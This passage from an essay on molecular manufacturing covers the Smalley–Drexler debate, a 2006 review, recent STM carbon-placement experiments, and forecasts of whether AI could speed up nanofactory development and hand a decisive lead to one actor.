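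Smalley gave two reasons. Several atoms take part in even a simple reaction, and he thought a machine would need a separate finger to control each one. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into the tiny space where the reaction happens. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off where it should.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so a machine can position the whole molecule without gripping each atom, as enzymes and ribosomes do. Smalley then asked where an assembler would get its enzymes. He wrote that enzymes work in water, and that water-based chemistry can't make steel or a silicon crystal. If Drexler meant to do without water, he was relying on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

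Drexler answered that a nanofactory would handle parts with computers, conveyors and positioning arms, and would contain no enzymes. Spare components would take over from broken ones. If pushing two molecules together gave the wrong product, engineers would change the position, the molecules or the surroundings, or choose something else to build. Smalley replied that a push would certainly cause a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very short list of reactions would work reliably.

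The objection about fingers missed Drexler's proposal. The objection about the short list, which nobody could settle by exchanging letters, is much better because the number of reliable reactions determines what a nanofactory could make. A machine that could only place carbon on silicon might be valuable to a chip company but unable to make weapons or copy itself.

### A review that declined to predict

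Drexler also asked for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing. The closest he got was about four pages in the National Research Council's 2006 report. The committee wrote that such systems would need very low error rates, very high speeds and near-perfect energy efficiency to make large objects. Efficiency matters partly because wasted energy becomes heat. By Phoenix's own figures, a metre-wide nanofactory making 4 kilograms every three hours would use nearly 190 kilowatts. If the real machine needed ten times as much energy, it would have to get rid of almost two megawatts of heat or run much more slowly.

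The committee concluded that the speeds, error rates and efficiencies such systems might reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. The tools for making many of these structures did not exist at the time. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theory.

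The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket and to recent studies of space elevators. Rockets reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's study, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison leaves open whether molecular manufacturing can be built, as the committee intended.

According to Open Philanthropy, the committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. That is only modest support for them, because few scientists had examined them closely and nobody had formally published a comprehensive criticism. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But its report discussed the subject on only two pages, and seemed to be about free-moving assemblers rather than factories.

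### Two routes from present tools

The specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle, but they disagreed about how to reach it. Drexler favoured a "soft" route that begins with DNA and proteins, which can fold themselves into planned shapes. He imagined a kind of 3D printer working in liquid, with light signals moving its head in steps of about a nanometre. The head would uncover chosen sites on a surface, and building blocks drifting in the liquid would attach there. This printer would be too floppy to place small molecules accurately, so engineers would have to use it to build stiffer machines, then use those to build even stiffer ones.

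Jones also preferred the soft route. He could not see how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, but he couldn't rule it out. Moriarty was more enthusiastic about the "hard" route, which uses scanning probe microscopes to move atoms and molecules directly. He expected it to work only for a limited range of materials and doubted that anyone could scale it up to large objects.

### Placing carbon two atoms at a time

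The clearest recent progress has come on the hard route. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp tip just above a flat surface. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, inverted this arrangement, as Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues described in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025). A flat silicon chip hangs over a surface scattered with tall molecules, and each molecule serves as both a tip for imaging the chip and a tool for changing it.

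In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, reported building small carbon patterns this way. They worked in a vacuum at about −269 °C and repeated four steps:

1. Knock two hydrogen atoms off the chip's coating to expose two reactive silicon atoms.
2. Use a voltage to remove an iodine atom from the end of a tool molecule, which exposes a reactive pair of carbon atoms.
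3. With the voltage off, press the chip against the tool, pull it back and take an image, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time.
4. Stop when the image shows that the carbon pair has moved from the tool to the chip.

Their largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. They also joined two pairs to make a four-carbon chain. The success rate for each kind of placement ranged from 84 to 97 per cent. Freitas and Merkle, who had written about self-copying machines two decades earlier, were among the co-authors.

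A month later, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reported that when the company's researchers used the same tool on bare silicon, it left carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. Often it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. Because the results were so unpredictable, the researchers could seldom carry out more than about five planned steps in a row. They then shortened the tool's legs and replaced one germanium atom in it with carbon. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 recorded attempts, and they used it to take out about ten atoms in sequence.

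These results support part of what Smalley and Drexler each argued in 2003. Smalley was right that pushing molecules together often produces the wrong reaction, and very few reliable reactions are known so far. But the chemistry needed neither water nor enzymes, and the researchers fixed their problem the way Drexler had said they would, by changing the molecule in one case and its surroundings in the other.

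Current techniques are still very far from what a nanofactory would need. One of Phoenix's nanoblocks would contain up to 1.4 billion atoms, or 700 million pairs. Placing one pair a minute would take about 1,300 years, while Drexler's rate of a million operations a second would take twelve minutes. A fabricator could make only about one error in a billion placements if it were to have an even chance of building a block without mistakes. Designs could tolerate some errors, but the best of the carbon placements failed about once in 36 attempts. Even 163 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2 per cent.

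Each tool molecule delivers one carbon pair, and then the operators move the chip to a fresh molecule made by conventional chemistry. The experiments demonstrate the chemical step a fabricator would have to repeat, but nobody has built a device that reloads its own tools, runs at room temperature or makes any part of another such device.

### Automated microscopes, DNA and designed proteins

Other laboratories are automating the microscope work. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues trained an AI system to choose the voltage, current and speed for dragging carbon monoxide molecules across copper (*Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, 2025). It arranged 37 of them into a planned lattice. When the microscope's tip changed shape and the molecules began to move the wrong way, a person had to restore the tip. The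 molecules only rest on the copper in a flat pattern, so the work is good practice in positioning but does not join parts into a solid product.

Moriarty's group has built small clusters of metal by transferring atoms one at a time from a microscope tip. Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026) review the group's work in *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* and expect machine learning to do more of this manipulation. They also report that some of the group's images showed bright lines between molecules exactly where hydrogen bonds should have been. Other researchers then showed that movement of the probe could produce such lines. A factory's inspection system would have to distinguish these artefacts from real bonds billions of times.

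On the soft route, researchers can fold DNA into programmed shapes and build artificial molecular machines, as Ventura notes in *Engines of Creation at 40* (2026). In 2018 a group in Munich made a DNA arm that electric fields could swing to chosen positions within milliseconds. Such an arm has the programmable movement a fabricator needs but is too flexible to hold a small molecule over a particular atom.

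Researchers also use AI to predict and design proteins, according to Ventura. This may eventually help with the soft route, since Drexler's printer would need many proteins that fit together. But designing a single protein is much simpler than designing a machine that carries a building block to a chosen place, attaches it and goes back for another.

### Forecasts, including one that has partly expired

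In 2003 CRN expected molecular manufacturing within three decades and thought it might take only ten years. No fabricator existed by 2013, and the longer forecast runs out in 2033. The largest carbon pattern so far has 18 atoms, so that forecast will probably fail too unless AI greatly speeds up the work.

Drexler and Phoenix were more careful, telling Open Philanthropy that a dangerous or transformative version might be possible within a decade if there were substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Neither condition was met, so the decade since has hardly tested their estimate. Everyone else interviewed for the review expected it to take longer.

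The most detailed forecast is *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022) by Ben Snodin, who studied the subject at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It divides feasibility into stages. Snodin counted molecular machines that assemble small molecules as proven, because nature already has them. He gave a 50 per cent chance that fast, stiff, complex systems of the kind Drexler described are possible at all. For a version that could also make a wide range of excellent products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, and produce its own weight within three days, he estimated 5 to 25 per cent.

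Snodin gave a 20 to 70 per cent chance that a broader category of technology is possible, covering any nanoscale machinery with similar abilities. If it is possible, he thought it equally likely to arrive before or after 2110. He gave it a 4 to 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2040, but only 1 to 2 per cent assuming it comes before AI transforms the world. Much of the chance of an early arrival therefore depended on AI.

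He called these guesses rough and unstable. He also guessed that the field had come perhaps a tenth of the way in 35 years. At that rate the rest would take more than 300 years, so his date of 2110 assumes that progress will speed up. He thought scanning probes were not the most promising approach, but the Canadian project he named as one of their main users has since produced the carbon patterns. AI has advanced greatly since 2022, so the part of his forecast that depends on AI needs the most revision.

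### Whether AI could skip the slow part

80,000 Hours warns that automating science could significantly shorten the time needed to develop molecular manufacturing. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable AI to design working nanosystems. In the comments on a 2022 essay by Drexler, he argued that physics and living cells give good reason to think such systems are possible. He expected machines with strong bonds throughout to surpass bacteria as aeroplanes surpass birds.

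Another participant replied that Yudkowsky was leaving out the intermediate steps and the large amount of physical work, probably by robots, that each step would require. The published measurements come from different laboratories with different equipment. A superintelligence could list many versions of the nanoscale world that fit such patchy data, but it would still have to do experiments to find out which is real.

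The carbon experiments support this reply. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the two bonds that might break differed in strength by only about 1 per cent, so the calculation alone gave little reason for confidence about which would break. In the experiments, the carbon pair ended up where the team wanted it in 327 of 351 attempts. A better simulation might have predicted this, but somebody would still have had to check it against a real surface.

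AI can't skip the experiments, but it could still make the programme much shorter. Suppose the remaining work would take people 30 years, with 20 spent on design and analysis and 10 on building instruments and running experiments. An AI that did the design and analysis a thousand times faster would reduce the total to just over ten years. Running many microscopes at once would shorten it further, except where each experiment depends on the result of the one before. AI could also choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. Ten years or less would be very fast compared with progress over the last forty years, though far from overnight.

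AI would also affect who develops molecular manufacturing first. If only one company or government had an AI good enough to develop it, that lead in AI would become a lead in nanotechnology, and outsiders might see little of the work.

### What gradual progress would change

The people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought that, unless there was a secret programme, sudden progress was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely. Snodin also expected a long period with clear warning signs. But even with twenty years of warning, governments might find that the first to finish could double its number of factories every day while the others were still a month behind.

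Gradual progress would mainly weaken the premise that rivals can't catch up in time, because they could follow each step and buy the intermediate tools. The premise of fast doubling would also fail at first if early factories took months to copy themselves. Meanwhile, cheaper ordinary manufacturing would reduce the advantage of owning a molecular factory.

How long this protection lasted would depend on whether rivals could get the leader's improvements. Suppose the first self-copying factory takes a year to double its capacity, and engineers halve the doubling time every year. A leader with a two-year head start has eight times its original capacity when a rival begins with one factory. If the rival can buy or copy the latest model, the ratio stays at eight to one. If it has to repeat every stage itself, the leader has 4,096 times the rival's capacity two years later, even though the leader's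 growth looked slow at first.

Slow development would not undermine the other two premises. Engineers would have more time to prepare designs, though so would their rivals. Whether a nanofactory's products would win a war depends on the weapons and the people using them, not on how long the factory took to develop.

The pace of development also matters for Umbrello and Baum's *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018), which assesses whether the technology would do more good than harm. They weigh its effects on wealth, the environment, military affairs, surveillance, AI and space travel, without quantifying them. They expect large environmental benefits, mainly from cheap solar power and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and harm from faster computers that could make AI more dangerous. The net effect seems positive to them, but they reach no definitive conclusion.

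They tentatively expect even the military effects to be good, because cheap precision weapons might lead nuclear powers to give up their warheads. They add that arms races are not inevitable, since only about ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons and only two of those ran an open-ended race. The comparison is weak because nuclear weapons are difficult and expensive to make, and nanofactories are supposed to remove those obstacles. Their hope for disarmament also depends on several powers getting the new weapons at about the same time. If one power got them years before the rest, the others would have a strong reason to keep their warheads.
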